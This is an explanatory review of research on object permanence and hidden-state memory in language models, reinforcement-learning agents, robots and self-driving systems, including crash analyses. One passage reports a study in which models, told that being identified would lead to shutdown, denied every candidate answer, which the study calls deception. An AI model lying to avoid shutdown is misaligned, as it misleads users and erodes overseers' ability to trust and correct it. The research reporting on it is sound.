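The host must say yes with probability 1 if the secret is "galaxy" and with probability 0 if it is "jungle". But Hₜ₋₁ and xₜ are identical in the two cases, so the probability of saying yes is too, and it cannot be both 1 and 0. Answering at random doesn't help, because any probability between 0 and 1 would sometimes give the wrong answer whichever word is the secret. The same argument works whenever at least two secrets fit the dialogue and a question has different correct answers for them.

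Baldelli and colleagues conclude that a system without private state cannot both leave its secret undetermined by the public dialogue and stay consistent with a fixed secret. Their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that such a system cannot choose between two words and then answer correctly for whichever one it chose. The proof does not rule out a system that always plays with the word "jungle", which needs no private state, never contradicts itself and reveals nothing about its word in its first game.

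It also doesn't exclude a system that invents its answers but keeps them consistent with one another. Chat systems often fail to maintain even that consistency. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with Hangman, and all three responded as though they had chosen a word. Gemini's displayed reasoning summaries showed that it picked "galaxy" in the first turn, but in the second it answered that there was no A because the word was "jungle".

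### Asking the same host several questions at once

A single dialogue contains only one answer to each question. Researchers can copy the dialogue, continue each copy differently, and check whether all of the answers fit the same secret.

In Baldelli and colleagues' fork test, a program plays four turns and then splits the dialogue into branches. In one branch, it asks the host to reveal its secret. In each of the others, it asks whether the secret is a particular candidate. The five candidates include the revealed secret, and all fit the dialogue so far. The host passes if it confirms the secret it revealed, denies the others and has not already given the secret away. Besides Hangman, the researchers used a game in which the model has a hidden illness and a medical student asks about symptoms. If the illness changed partway through, the student would be practising on a patient with inconsistent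 symptoms.

The table gives the percentage of 50 games passed by some of the systems they tested.

| System | Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | Hangman, Qwen3 235B | Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 12 | 12 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Mem0 (retrieval) | 6 | 8 | 50 | 20 | 18 |
| MemoryOS (retrieval) | 14 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 82 | 98 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
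| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 72 | 78 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
| Private notes, updated by a fixed routine | 98 | 100 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

Retrieval systems save parts of a conversation and look them up later. They did little better than plain chat, except that Mem0 scored 50% on diagnosis with GPT-OSS 120B. In one Hangman game, Mem0 retrieved the player's guesses and the number of lives but not the secret word, because the word had never appeared in the conversation. Private notes are a short text that the system updates and gives back to the model without showing it to the user. They usually used fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as keeping all the reasoning.

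Having somewhere to write was not always enough for a model to pass. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the diagnosis games with any system. Baldelli and colleagues report that its plain version tended to name the illness in front of the student, a failure to keep the secret private that more storage would not correct.

*LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test that used a number between one and ten. The researchers began each dialogue with a message in which the model says it has thought of a number. They then asked about one number at a time, 200 times each, always right after that message. If the model has a number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. For seven of the 17 models, they added up to 0 because the model denied every number every time. But a sum near 1 doesn't prove that the model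 has chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.09 for numbers from one to ten, but 2.18 for numbers from one to three.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested models with a guessing game in which the model chose one of ten targets. After every turn, they used a separate copy of the dialogue to ask the model which target it had chosen. GPT-4o never visibly contradicted itself in the main dialogue, but the target it named in the copies changed on 43% of turns when the targets were numbers and on 23% when they were objects. The named target changed at least once in every game.

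Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to give the ten targets the same probabilities throughout a game. In effect, they tried to train the exception the theorem allows, a system that works out the same secret from the same opening. Changes fell from 37% of turns to 14%, but 95% of games still had at least one, and the model contradicted itself openly in all of them.

A model may deny every candidate even when it has a secret. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) ran a fork test in which the model had to write its chosen object in every reply, which kept the choice in its context. Under neutral instructions, none of the three models denied every candidate. When told that being identified would lead to shutdown, Qwen3 235B did so in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception. The models are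 unlikely to have lost the secret, because they had written the object down. However, the score counts only the yes-or-no answers, so a model that wrote down a new object in each branch would get the same result as one that lied about the old object.

### Five games of Bulls and Cows

Kocakir and Ugurdag used Bulls and Cows, a game in which a program can identify the turn where the host contradicts itself. The host picks a number with five different digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2. There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can check which of them fit all the answers so far. If none fits, the host has contradicted itself. With an honest host, a median of 3,864 numbers still fit after one guess, 542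 after two and 5 after four.

They first simulated hosts without a number. One ignored the earlier guesses and gave each new guess an answer that was plausible on its own. It had contradicted itself in 12% of games by the second turn, in 79% by the fifth and in all by the seventh. Such a host seems honest at first because almost any answer fits an early guess. Another host correctly accounted for the history on 95% of turns but still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

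On 26 November 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode played five games against a laptop, which read its guesses aloud and always chose a number that fit every answer so far. In every game, the assistant said it had picked a number and then contradicted itself. The first contradictions came at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. In the fourth game, only 73685 fit the assistant's first six answers, but when the laptop guessed 73685, the assistant answered +2. When asked for its number at the end, the assistant named one in four games, and each of those numbers contradicted at least four of its answers. In the other game, it said it had forgotten.

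The games don't prove on their own that the assistant had no number, because scoring guesses is error-prone and a host that had a number could also contradict itself by scoring badly. In the fifth game, the assistant gave the same score five times in a row, which looks more like repetition than scoring. The sample is also small, from one account on one day. But the results are what one would expect from a system with nowhere to keep a number.

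### A host that never contradicts itself

A better host could avoid all these contradictions without choosing a number in advance. Before each answer, it could list the numbers that fit its earlier answers, pick one at random, score the guess against it and forget it. Its answers would always be consistent and would have the same probabilities as those of a host that had picked a number at random before the game.

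To see why, let S be the set of all the numbers and Cₜ the set that still fits after t answers, with vertical bars for the size of a set. The host without a number gives its first answer with probability |C₁|/|S|, its second with probability |C₂|/|C₁|, and so on. The probability of the whole series is

(|C₁|/|S|) × (|C₂|/|C₁|) × … × (|Cₜ|/|Cₜ₋₁|) = |Cₜ|/|S|

A host with a number gives the same series whenever its number is in Cₜ, which also has probability |Cₜ|/|S|. In the first voice game, for instance, 3,864 numbers fit after one answer and 186 after two. A host without a number would give those two answers with probability 3,864/27,216 × 186/3,864 = 186/27,216, or 0.7%. A host with a number would give them if it had picked one of those 186 numbers, which has the same probability. In the simulations, games with either kind of host lasted 5.92 guesses on average.

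Nobody can tell these hosts apart by examining a single finished game. A third host could exploit this by always giving the answer that leaves the most numbers still possible. It also never contradicts itself, but its games lasted 8.37 guesses on average.

A host that has chosen a number reveals the same one in every copy of the dialogue, so comparing copies can show whether it has chosen one. The regeneration check proposed by Shanahan and colleagues relies on this comparison, which a single transcript does not allow.

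### Kept reasoning and tools

The theorem applies only to systems whose replies depend on nothing but the public dialogue. Many reasoning models also write text that the user doesn't see, which many products discard after each turn. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI now lets developers keep this text, and newer Claude models keep it by default. A model that writes "the word is jungle" in reasoning that the software keeps can read the word again on the next turn. In the fork test, keeping all the reasoning raised Hangman scores to between 82% and 98%. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes the secret there. OpenAI does not document whether its voice mode keeps any reasoning.

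A tool can take over more of the job. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a program outside the model pick the number, store it where the model cannot read it, and score each guess. Before the first guess, the program publishes

h = SHA256(ρ ‖ s)

where s is the number, ρ is a long random string, and SHA256 is a standard function whose output is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. At the end, the program reveals both, and the player checks that they produce h. The program cannot switch to another number without the player noticing. The random string stops the player from finding the number by trying all 27,216. Kocakir and Ugurdag have not yet tested the design with a live assistant. Like the tracker that follows the cups in Track, Then Bind, it would solve the game without showing anything about what the model can do.

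### Whether either ability is object permanence

There is a reasonable case for applying the term to entity tracking. The story about Emma mentions the photo once, then describes other things, and does not state that the photo is still where she left it. To place the photo in the basket, a model has to treat objects as staying put unless something moves them, just as an infant has to with a box behind a screen.

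However, the sentence about the photo remains in the context, so a model can answer by looking it up, whereas a box behind a screen is out of sight. Tang and colleagues found that removing one pill made some models leave out another, which suggests that those models rely on matching words. The published tests also don't include a story in which a character puts a key in a box and then carries the box to another room. That case would best separate the two explanations, because the last sentence that mentions the key would give the wrong room. It would be worth testing in text, since video models had particular trouble with objects in moving containers.

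The case for secrets is weaker. Object permanence is the expectation that a hidden object, such as a ball under a cup, exists whether or not anyone remembers it, whereas a secret word exists only if the host has a record of it. The two games look alike to the player because in both something hidden has to stay the same, but when a chat system has no record of a word, it would be a mistake to expect one to persist. A person who forgets which number they picked has a lapse of memory and still expects the furniture to be there when they open their eyes. The success of private notes supports this distinction, because a short text file fixed most of the failures without changing anything that the model had learned about objects.

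## Search tasks for agents

A language model can pass a search test by naming the right drawer, but an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, has to go to the drawer and open it. Tests of agents closely resemble Piaget's search tests, and their results can mislead. An agent may fail because it moves badly, or succeed through a habit that doesn't depend on expecting the object to be there.

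The simplest search strategy is to head for the place where the object was last visible. An agent that does this will often find a ball behind a wall just by continuing to move the way it was going while the ball was in view, so its success may not show object permanence. Piaget had the same doubt about infants who look further along a moving object's path.

### The O-PIAAGETS tasks

*Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022) introduced O-PIAAGETS, a test battery of over 13,000 task variants based on experiments with people and animals. It runs in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena where an agent gains reward by reaching green and yellow balls and loses it by touching red zones.

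*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of task. The first two come from tests on primates and the third from an experiment with chicks.

| Task | What the agent sees | What it has to do | Control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | A ball falls into one of three walled areas | Climb the ramp into that area, which has no way out | The walls are transparent or missing |
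| Grid | A ball falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes | Drop into that hole | The holes are shallow, so the ball stays visible |
| Rolling ball | A ball rolls from the centre to one side, behind a wall | Go behind that wall | The ball stays visible |

The control versions require much the same movements but not object permanence. An agent that passes them but fails the versions with hidden objects probably has trouble with the hiding rather than the movement.

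In some rolling-ball tasks, the lights go out while the ball is midway between the two sides. When they come back on, the ball is gone, and the agent has to infer where it went, either from its earlier movement or because only one wall could hide it. An agent that goes to the last place the ball was visible won't find it. Going behind the largest wall often works, but it doesn't help in tasks with three equal cups or with holes in the floor.

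### Trained agents, children and a simple rule

Voudouris and colleagues trained ten agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. Five used PPO, a method that adjusts the agent's choice of actions directly. The other five used Dreamer-v3, which also learns to predict what will happen next. The five agents for each method followed different training programmes of 2 to 10 million steps. The first programme contained only simple tasks, such as walking around a wall. The second added 300 control tasks to these, and the third added all the control tasks. The fourth and fifth matched the second and third but also included 300 hidden-ball tasks.

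The researchers then tested the agents on 4,202 tasks, 1,830 of which had a hidden ball. For comparison, they also tested agents that moved at random and a rule-based agent that approached any ball it could see, avoided red zones and went around walls, but had no memory. Thirty children aged four to seven played 51 of the tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent and training | Simple tasks | Cups: control, hidden | Grid: control, hidden | Rolling ball: control, hidden |
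|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 34 | 13, 7 | 9, 3 | 7, 3 |
| PPO, simple tasks | 75 | 5, 0 | 28, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Dreamer, simple tasks | 80 | 4, 2 | 44, 4 | 13, 7 |
| Dreamer, plus all controls | 18 | 1, 0 | 70, 6 | 41, 21 |
| Dreamer, plus 300 controls and 300 hidden | 11 | 6, 7 | 21, 6 | 27, 25 |
| Rule-based agent | 99 | 42, 11 | 58, 4 | 68, 49 |
| Children | 99 | 47, 61 | 71, 69 | 71, 68 |

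Most of the trained agents' failures provide little evidence about object permanence, because the agents also failed when they could see the ball. The two agents trained longest passed only 5% and 10% of the simple tasks, far fewer than an agent moving at random.

The Dreamer agent that trained on all the controls gives the clearest result. On the grid, it reached a visible ball as often as children did but a hidden one only 6% of the time. If it had moved equally well and picked a hole at random, it would have succeeded in about 6% of tasks with 12 holes and 18% of those with four. But its training included no hidden-ball tasks, so it had little reason to go where it saw no ball, even if it kept a record of the ball.

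The rolling-ball task shows why beating random movement is weak evidence of object permanence. The last Dreamer agent in the table succeeded eight times as often as random movement, but the rule-based agent, which has no memory, succeeded twice as often as that Dreamer agent. An agent that keeps walking around walls will sometimes find the ball.

Children failed about a third of the hidden-ball tasks, years after they would have acquired object permanence. On two of the three tasks they did about as badly when the balls were visible, so most of their errors must have come from something else, such as trouble with the controls. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence, but they limit this conclusion to the training programmes and settings they used.

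### Working out why an agent failed

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, tried to separate the causes of failure statistically. If an agent copes with difficult routes and long delays but fails when a wall hides the ball, the wall is the likely problem. Their model estimates several abilities at once from an agent's results on many tasks. For the part that concerns hiding, it uses

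performance = M × σ(P − nt)

where M is how well the agent's memory copes with the task, P is its level of object permanence, n is the number of possible hiding places and t is how long the ball has been hidden. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the model multiplies the two terms, a good memory cannot make up for a lack of permanence.

To check the method, one team invented 30 sets of results from agents with known abilities, and a second team tried to infer those abilities from the results. The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It did not detect the agents that only mimicked permanence, for instance by going to the ball's last visible position. It also misjudged an agent that had permanence only in cup tasks, concluding that the agent lacked permanence and had trouble with platforms. Every hidden-ball task except the cup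 tasks contained a platform, so the results could not distinguish a lack of permanence from trouble with platforms.

Control problems also make the results of an early test of language models hard to interpret. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro steer an agent in Animal-AI. The models only occasionally succeeded on the object permanence tasks. But they moved by writing commands such as "turn 90 degrees" and received one picture after each set of commands, so they often narrowly missed balls in plain view.

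### Remembering which box

*Towards mental time travel* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well agents remember which hidden object is where. The agent stands in a simulated room, facing three identical boxes. In each box in turn, an object pops up several times before dropping back inside. The lids close, the agent has to turn its back, and it then receives an instruction to go to the box with a particular object.

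The researchers compared three kinds of memory. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a state of fixed size. TransformerXL attends to every moment in a window of the recent past. HCAM, their own design, cuts the past into chunks and stores a summary of each. It gives every chunk i a relevance score Rᵢ by comparing its summary with the current input, then examines only the k most relevant chunks in detail:

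recalled information = Σ Rᵢ × attention(input, chunkᵢ)

With 50 chunks of 20 moments each and k = 4, the network compares the input with 50 summaries and 80 moments instead of all 1,000 moments.

With no delay between objects, HCAM agents learned the task quickly, TransformerXL agents learned more slowly and less reliably, and LSTM agents did not learn it. With a 30-second delay after each object, HCAM agents still did well, while TransformerXL agents stayed near chance even after twice as much training.

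The training delays ranged from 0 to 30 seconds, so the 30-second test does not show that HCAM can handle longer delays than those it trained on. Lampinen and colleagues did find that HCAM could generalize beyond its training conditions in a task about learning the names of objects, which did not involve hidden objects. After training with at most two interruptions, HCAM agents performed better than TransformerXL agents when tested with ten.

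All the agents received explicit training, earning rewards for finding objects they had seen go into boxes. They also had to reconstruct their current picture and instruction from their internal activity, and they did not learn without this extra objective. The boxes never moved, so an agent only had to connect each object with a place. The TransformerXL agents' failure at long delays therefore looks like a failure of recall and is not evidence that they treated the objects as gone.

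### Robots that watch an object being hidden

Recent robot experiments separate choosing the wrong place from handling the object badly. In *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a controller that generates the robot's next movements together with a prediction of the resulting video. The first version receives only the current view. The second also receives the first frame and up to seven recent ones, and the third receives frames from the whole history, sampled once or twice a second. The fourth has a streaming memory, which is a fixed-size table with an update rule much like Gated DeltaNet's.

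In a simulated task, the robot covers three coloured blocks with identical cups and then has to uncover them in the order red, green, blue. The version that saw only the current view succeeded in 12 of 50 trials, and guessing the order would succeed in about eight. The version with recent frames succeeded in 39 trials, the one with the full history in 35, and the one with the streaming memory in 49.

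The researchers then used a real two-armed robot and three identical blue cups. A person slides the cups forward in random order so that one covers a red block, and the robot must lift that cup and set it down beside the block. Each version trained on 100 demonstrations of this basic task. Three of the variants below were new to the robot, but it also trained on 100 separate demonstrations of the cup swap. The table gives successes out of 20.

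| Test | Current view | Recent frames | Full history | Streaming memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 6 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Ten-second wait | 7 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Arm pushed to a wrong cup | 0 | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| Block hidden a second time, under another cup | 4 | 11 | 8 | 20 |
| Two cups swapped | 6 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

After the ten-second wait, the recent frames no longer showed the object being hidden, and the version that received only those frames chose a wrong cup in all 12 of its failures. The version with the full history chose the right cup every time but failed to lift it in six trials, so its 70% success rate understates how well it remembered the object's location. Zhang and colleagues attribute the bad grasps to pauses, which occurred because this version took more than three seconds to compute each two seconds of movement.

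Slow computation can also stop a robot from seeing what it needs to remember. *MemoryWAM* (2026) reports that, in a similar shell game, a controller with a full history was so slow that it missed the swaps.

When the person uncovered the block and hid it under another cup, the versions with recent frames or a full history sometimes lifted the first cup, which resembles the A-not-B error. Their training, in which the block went under only one cup, is a more likely cause than a failure to hold back a practised movement, because the robot had not reached for the first cup earlier in the trial. The version with streaming memory had the same training but followed the block to the second cup in all 20 trials.

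This is good evidence that a robot can learn to retrieve an object it saw someone hide and can cope with some changes to the event. But the robot was explicitly trained to do this, and the new variants used the same cups, block and instruction.

In *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026), language-model agents observed a series of events in simulated homes without knowing what they would later be asked to do. They then carried out requests from memory, with no new observations. For the main model tested, storing pictures worked better than storing written descriptions. A description can leave out a detail that a later request depends on, such as which drawer someone closed.

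### Success without memory

In the test where the person pushed the arm, the version with only the current view lifted the cup beside the arm in all 20 trials. A robot can evidently use the position of its own arm as a cue, and in other tasks that cue may lead it to the right answer. *μVLA* (2026) tested controllers with and without memory on a simulated shell game in which the robot pushes the cup that hides a ball. Controllers without memory succeeded 83% to 90% of the time, and the best one with memory succeeded 95% of the time. Those without memory may have done so well because the arm starts towards the right cup early, and its position then shows which cup to push.

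The same controllers scored almost zero when they had to touch or pick up the cup, which they had not practised. A version whose input always included the first picture of the episode also scored almost zero, although it had scored 99% at pushing. The controllers probably lacked the skills for these tasks, since the information that was enough for pushing did not help.

Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) warn in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* that a robot may get around a memory test by such physical means. Their benchmark has 90 tasks, including ten controls that keep the necessary information in view. They also show that the definition of chance affects how good a result looks. Random movements succeeded once in 4,500 attempts, so almost any trained robot would look impressive by comparison. On seven tasks that require choosing among several objects, a robot without memory succeeded 33 times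 in 140 attempts, close to the average of 35 for a robot that moved perfectly but guessed which object to choose.

An agent's software tools can also find hidden objects for it. Agents in the video game Minecraft often call ready-made tools to locate and reach things, and some of these tools read the game's data about places the agent cannot see. *EviCraft* (2026) restricted agents and their tools to what the agent could perceive, which lowered performance when the agent had to locate a hidden target. When the tools were allowed to ignore walls again, agents regained 93% to 96% of the lost performance in two of the comparisons.

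Other agents find things by searching everywhere. In *CaP-X* (2026), a robot running code written by a language model searched for a lime by checking under three cups in turn. It had not seen where the lime went, but it had been told in its instructions that the lime was under one of them. Checking each cup is sensible, but it requires no memory of the lime. *Searching in Space and Time* (2025) therefore has separate tasks for objects that the agent may never have seen, in which it has to guess a likely place, such as a desk for a book.

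A robot that watches an object being hidden may also rely on its instructions. The real-robot tests by Zhang and colleagues, like VET-Bench, had no trials in which every cup was empty, so the robot never had to decide whether there was anything to find.

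## Hidden road users in driving systems

A car that loses track of a pedestrian behind a van may have too little room to stop when she comes out. Some driving systems keep an explicit record of each road user, with programmed rules for creating, updating and deleting it. Others use a neural network that learns what to carry over from one moment to the next. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators sometimes publish a second-by-second account of what its system had detected. These accounts are rare evidence of how driving systems handle hidden objects outside a laboratory.

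### How a tracker keeps and deletes an object

A tracker maintains a record, called a track, of each object's position, velocity and type. For every new frame, a typical tracker works as follows:

1. A detector finds objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.
2. The tracker uses each track's velocity to predict where that object should be now.
3. It matches detections to nearby predictions and corrects the matched tracks.
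4. It starts a new track for each detection that has no match.
5. It counts a miss for each track that has no match, and deletes the track after a set number of misses in a row.

Suppose the system processes ten frames a second and deletes a track after five consecutive frames without a detection. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second goes behind a van and comes out two seconds later. The system deletes her track after 0.5 seconds, when she has walked 0.7 metres, and has no record of her for the next 1.5 seconds. She comes out 2.8 metres from where she disappeared, and the system treats her as a new object with no known velocity. If it needs three detections to confirm a new track, that takes another 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 13 metres per second (about 30 mph) travels 2.6 metres.

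Allowing 20 misses would keep the pedestrian's track for the full two seconds, but the prediction becomes less reliable the longer she is hidden. At 1.0 to 1.8 metres per second, she may have moved 2.0 to 3.6 metres, or possibly less if she stopped behind the van. The higher limit would also keep false detections for longer, so the car might brake for people who don't exist. It is better to count a miss only when the sensors have a clear view of the predicted position, which is how a belief state treats an empty reading.

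### Memory that a network learns

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common kinds of learned memory in driving networks. One is a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of learned features that covers the car's surroundings. The network combines the grid for each new frame with earlier grids. The other kind stores queries, which are lists of numbers that each represent one object. Papais and colleagues' own network passes up to 600 queries from frame to frame with decreasing confidence. Its path planner also has a queue of the 50 strongest queries from each of the last four frames, which covers about two seconds at two frames a second.

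These designs can keep track of a pedestrian who is hidden from view, but the usual training discourages it. Researchers often train and test driving networks on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each. They normally discard the label for any object that returns no lidar or radar signal at that moment. A network that keeps reporting a pedestrian hidden behind a bus is therefore penalized for a false detection.

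Papais and colleagues restored the missing labels, filling the gaps in each object's path by interpolating between the positions before and after, or by briefly extending its last movement. This added about 400,000 labelled boxes to the original 932,000. They also changed SparseDrive, an existing driving network, so that it updates its queries in three stages. In simplified notation,

predicted = P(queries from the last frame)

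observed = O(new images, predicted)

kept = F(predicted, observed)

P doesn't use the new images, so an empty view cannot erase a query at that stage. For each object, F keeps the version with the higher confidence and refines it.

The table shows average precision for road users that the lidar and radar could not detect. Average precision combines the share of objects a network finds with the share of its reports that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Each row adds to the one above.

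| Network | Usual labels | Labels that include undetectable road users |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| With the prediction stage | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| With the merging stage | 0.000 | 0.194 |
| Full BeyondSight | – | 0.249 |

Adding only the new stages made no difference, and adding only the new labels made little difference. But Papais and colleagues did not try a training objective like the random-walk tracker's, which needed no labels for hidden positions, so their result doesn't show that driving networks need the extra labels.

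SparseDrive detected at least some of the hidden road users despite its scores of zero. The standard nuScenes scoring gives a zero to any detector that falls below a minimum level of precision and recall. Papais and colleagues also report how accurately SparseDrive forecast the paths of hidden road users, which they could calculate only if some of its predictions had matched.

The score of 0.249 is uncertain for two reasons. BeyondSight uses camera images, and a distant car may be visible to a camera without returning any laser light, so some of the "undetectable" road users were probably visible to the cameras. The interpolated labels also assume smooth movement. If a pedestrian stopped behind a van and then hurried out, a network that correctly showed her standing still could lose points, although the scoring allows larger position errors the longer someone has been out of sight.

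The evidence that this memory makes driving safer is weak. Papais and colleagues selected 600 moments when a hidden road user was about to come within 12 metres of the car's planned path. BeyondSight's plans were on average 0.56 metres from the path the human driver took, compared with 0.64 metres for SparseDrive. The collision rate was 0.08 for BeyondSight and 0.163 for SparseDrive. If these figures are percentages, as they are in the main results, the difference is about half a collision in 600 moments. No car drove the planned paths, so other road users could not react to them.

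*DREAM* (2026) reports that memory helps a network label lidar data, especially at long range, where the laser returns are sparse. Its example of occlusion shows objects that are only partly hidden, so the gain does not measure object permanence.

### Tempe: one person treated as a series of objects

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the car's system had recorded.

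| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
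| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until the impact. But each time it changed its classification of her, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking across the road.

Uber's system failed to identify and classify the pedestrian consistently, and treated her as a series of new objects. The timeline includes no period when anything hid her from the sensors.

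Keeping the pedestrian's tracking history might not have prevented the crash. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her classification had stayed the same long enough for the system to use some of her past positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

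The car's response was also a problem. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if doing so could avoid the collision entirely. The human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before impact.

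Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. It also classified her correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping her earlier positions.

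### San Francisco: a lost position and a person under the car

The collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved occlusion, but the system's errors began earlier. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) while trying to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, analysed the car's data, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the analysis in a regulatory filing.

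| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | She walks along the pavement | A correctly classified and tracked pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | The same track, still correct |
| −1.9 to −0.3 | The Nissan carries her, then throws her | Intermittent classification and tracking |
| −0.25 | She is lying in the lane | Occupied space ahead, so the car starts to brake and steer |
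| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | A collision, wrongly located at the car's side |
| 1.8 to 8.8 | The car moves off and drags her | Her legs, briefly detected but not classified or tracked |

The system had lost reliable track of the pedestrian before she was under the car. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that help locate a collision could detect only her raised leg because the rest of her body was largely hidden. The system combined the impact with an inaccurate track and classified it as a side collision. Its rules then required it to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.

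The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, it did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop. It finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a fault.

The dragging happened because the system had the wrong location for the pedestrian. Misclassification was not the cause, because the collision rules treated everything except a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, so the system responded to an unknown object as it would to a pedestrian.

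An expectation that objects persist could have helped, but only if the system had an accurate last position for the woman. A person who was in front of the bumper and has not come out on any side is probably under the car. But if the system had simply preserved its last track, it would have placed her beside the car. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side throughout the dragging, so better detection might have prevented it without any memory.

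Losing track of the woman probably did not cause the car's first impact with her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds earlier to avoid her, which was about when she landed in its lane. If it had braked after that moment but sooner than it did, the impact could have been less severe. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would probably have hit her too, but would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

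### What a crash report can show about a network

A crash report can show what a system detected and did, but usually not what its neural networks were capable of. The classifications and predicted paths in the Tempe timeline came from a chain of detectors and programmed rules, including a rule to disregard an object's history after it was reclassified. A network earlier in the chain might have encoded that the bicycle and the unknown object were the same thing without this appearing in the report. Finding out would require probing the network's activity.

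Crash reports also lack a control condition. The Cruise car lost track of a person who was tumbling, partly hidden and very close, all within three seconds. This one event can't show whether the car would have kept track of someone who walked behind a parked van. And when a car remembers a hidden pedestrian and slows down, there is no crash to investigate, so crash reports can't show how often memory works.

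Missing information also limits the analysis of the Cruise crash. Koopman (2024) relies on the published reports and notes that the technical one is redacted. Judging by their place in the analysis, the pages left nearly blank in the public version explain how the car interpreted the moments before and after it hit the pedestrian. Exponent depended on data from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

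Developers could learn more from the same recordings by editing them and running the system on them again. For example, they could remove a pedestrian from the sensor data recorded before she reaches the van, then see whether the system's predictions while the van blocks the view differ from those it made with the original recording. Any difference would have to come from the system's memory of her.

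### People the car has never detected

Memory cannot help with a person the car has never detected. A Bayes filter uses a survival probability to keep tracking people it has already detected, and a separate probability that an object appears to allow for new ones. If a car's tracker assumed that new targets first appear in open view, as Berry and Bucci's does, it would treat the space behind a row of parked vehicles as empty until somebody stepped out.

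On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of the right rear door of a car in a queue near a school, then run across the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. She had got out on the far side of the car from the Waymo, so the queue probably hid her until she emerged from it, although NTSB does not state whether the sensors had detected her earlier.

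Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the system detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. These figures support the claim that the car reacted quickly, but they come from the car's operator and do not settle whether it should have been travelling at 17 mph.

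The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the Waymo car that struck a child "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) away. In its preliminary account of March 2026, NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

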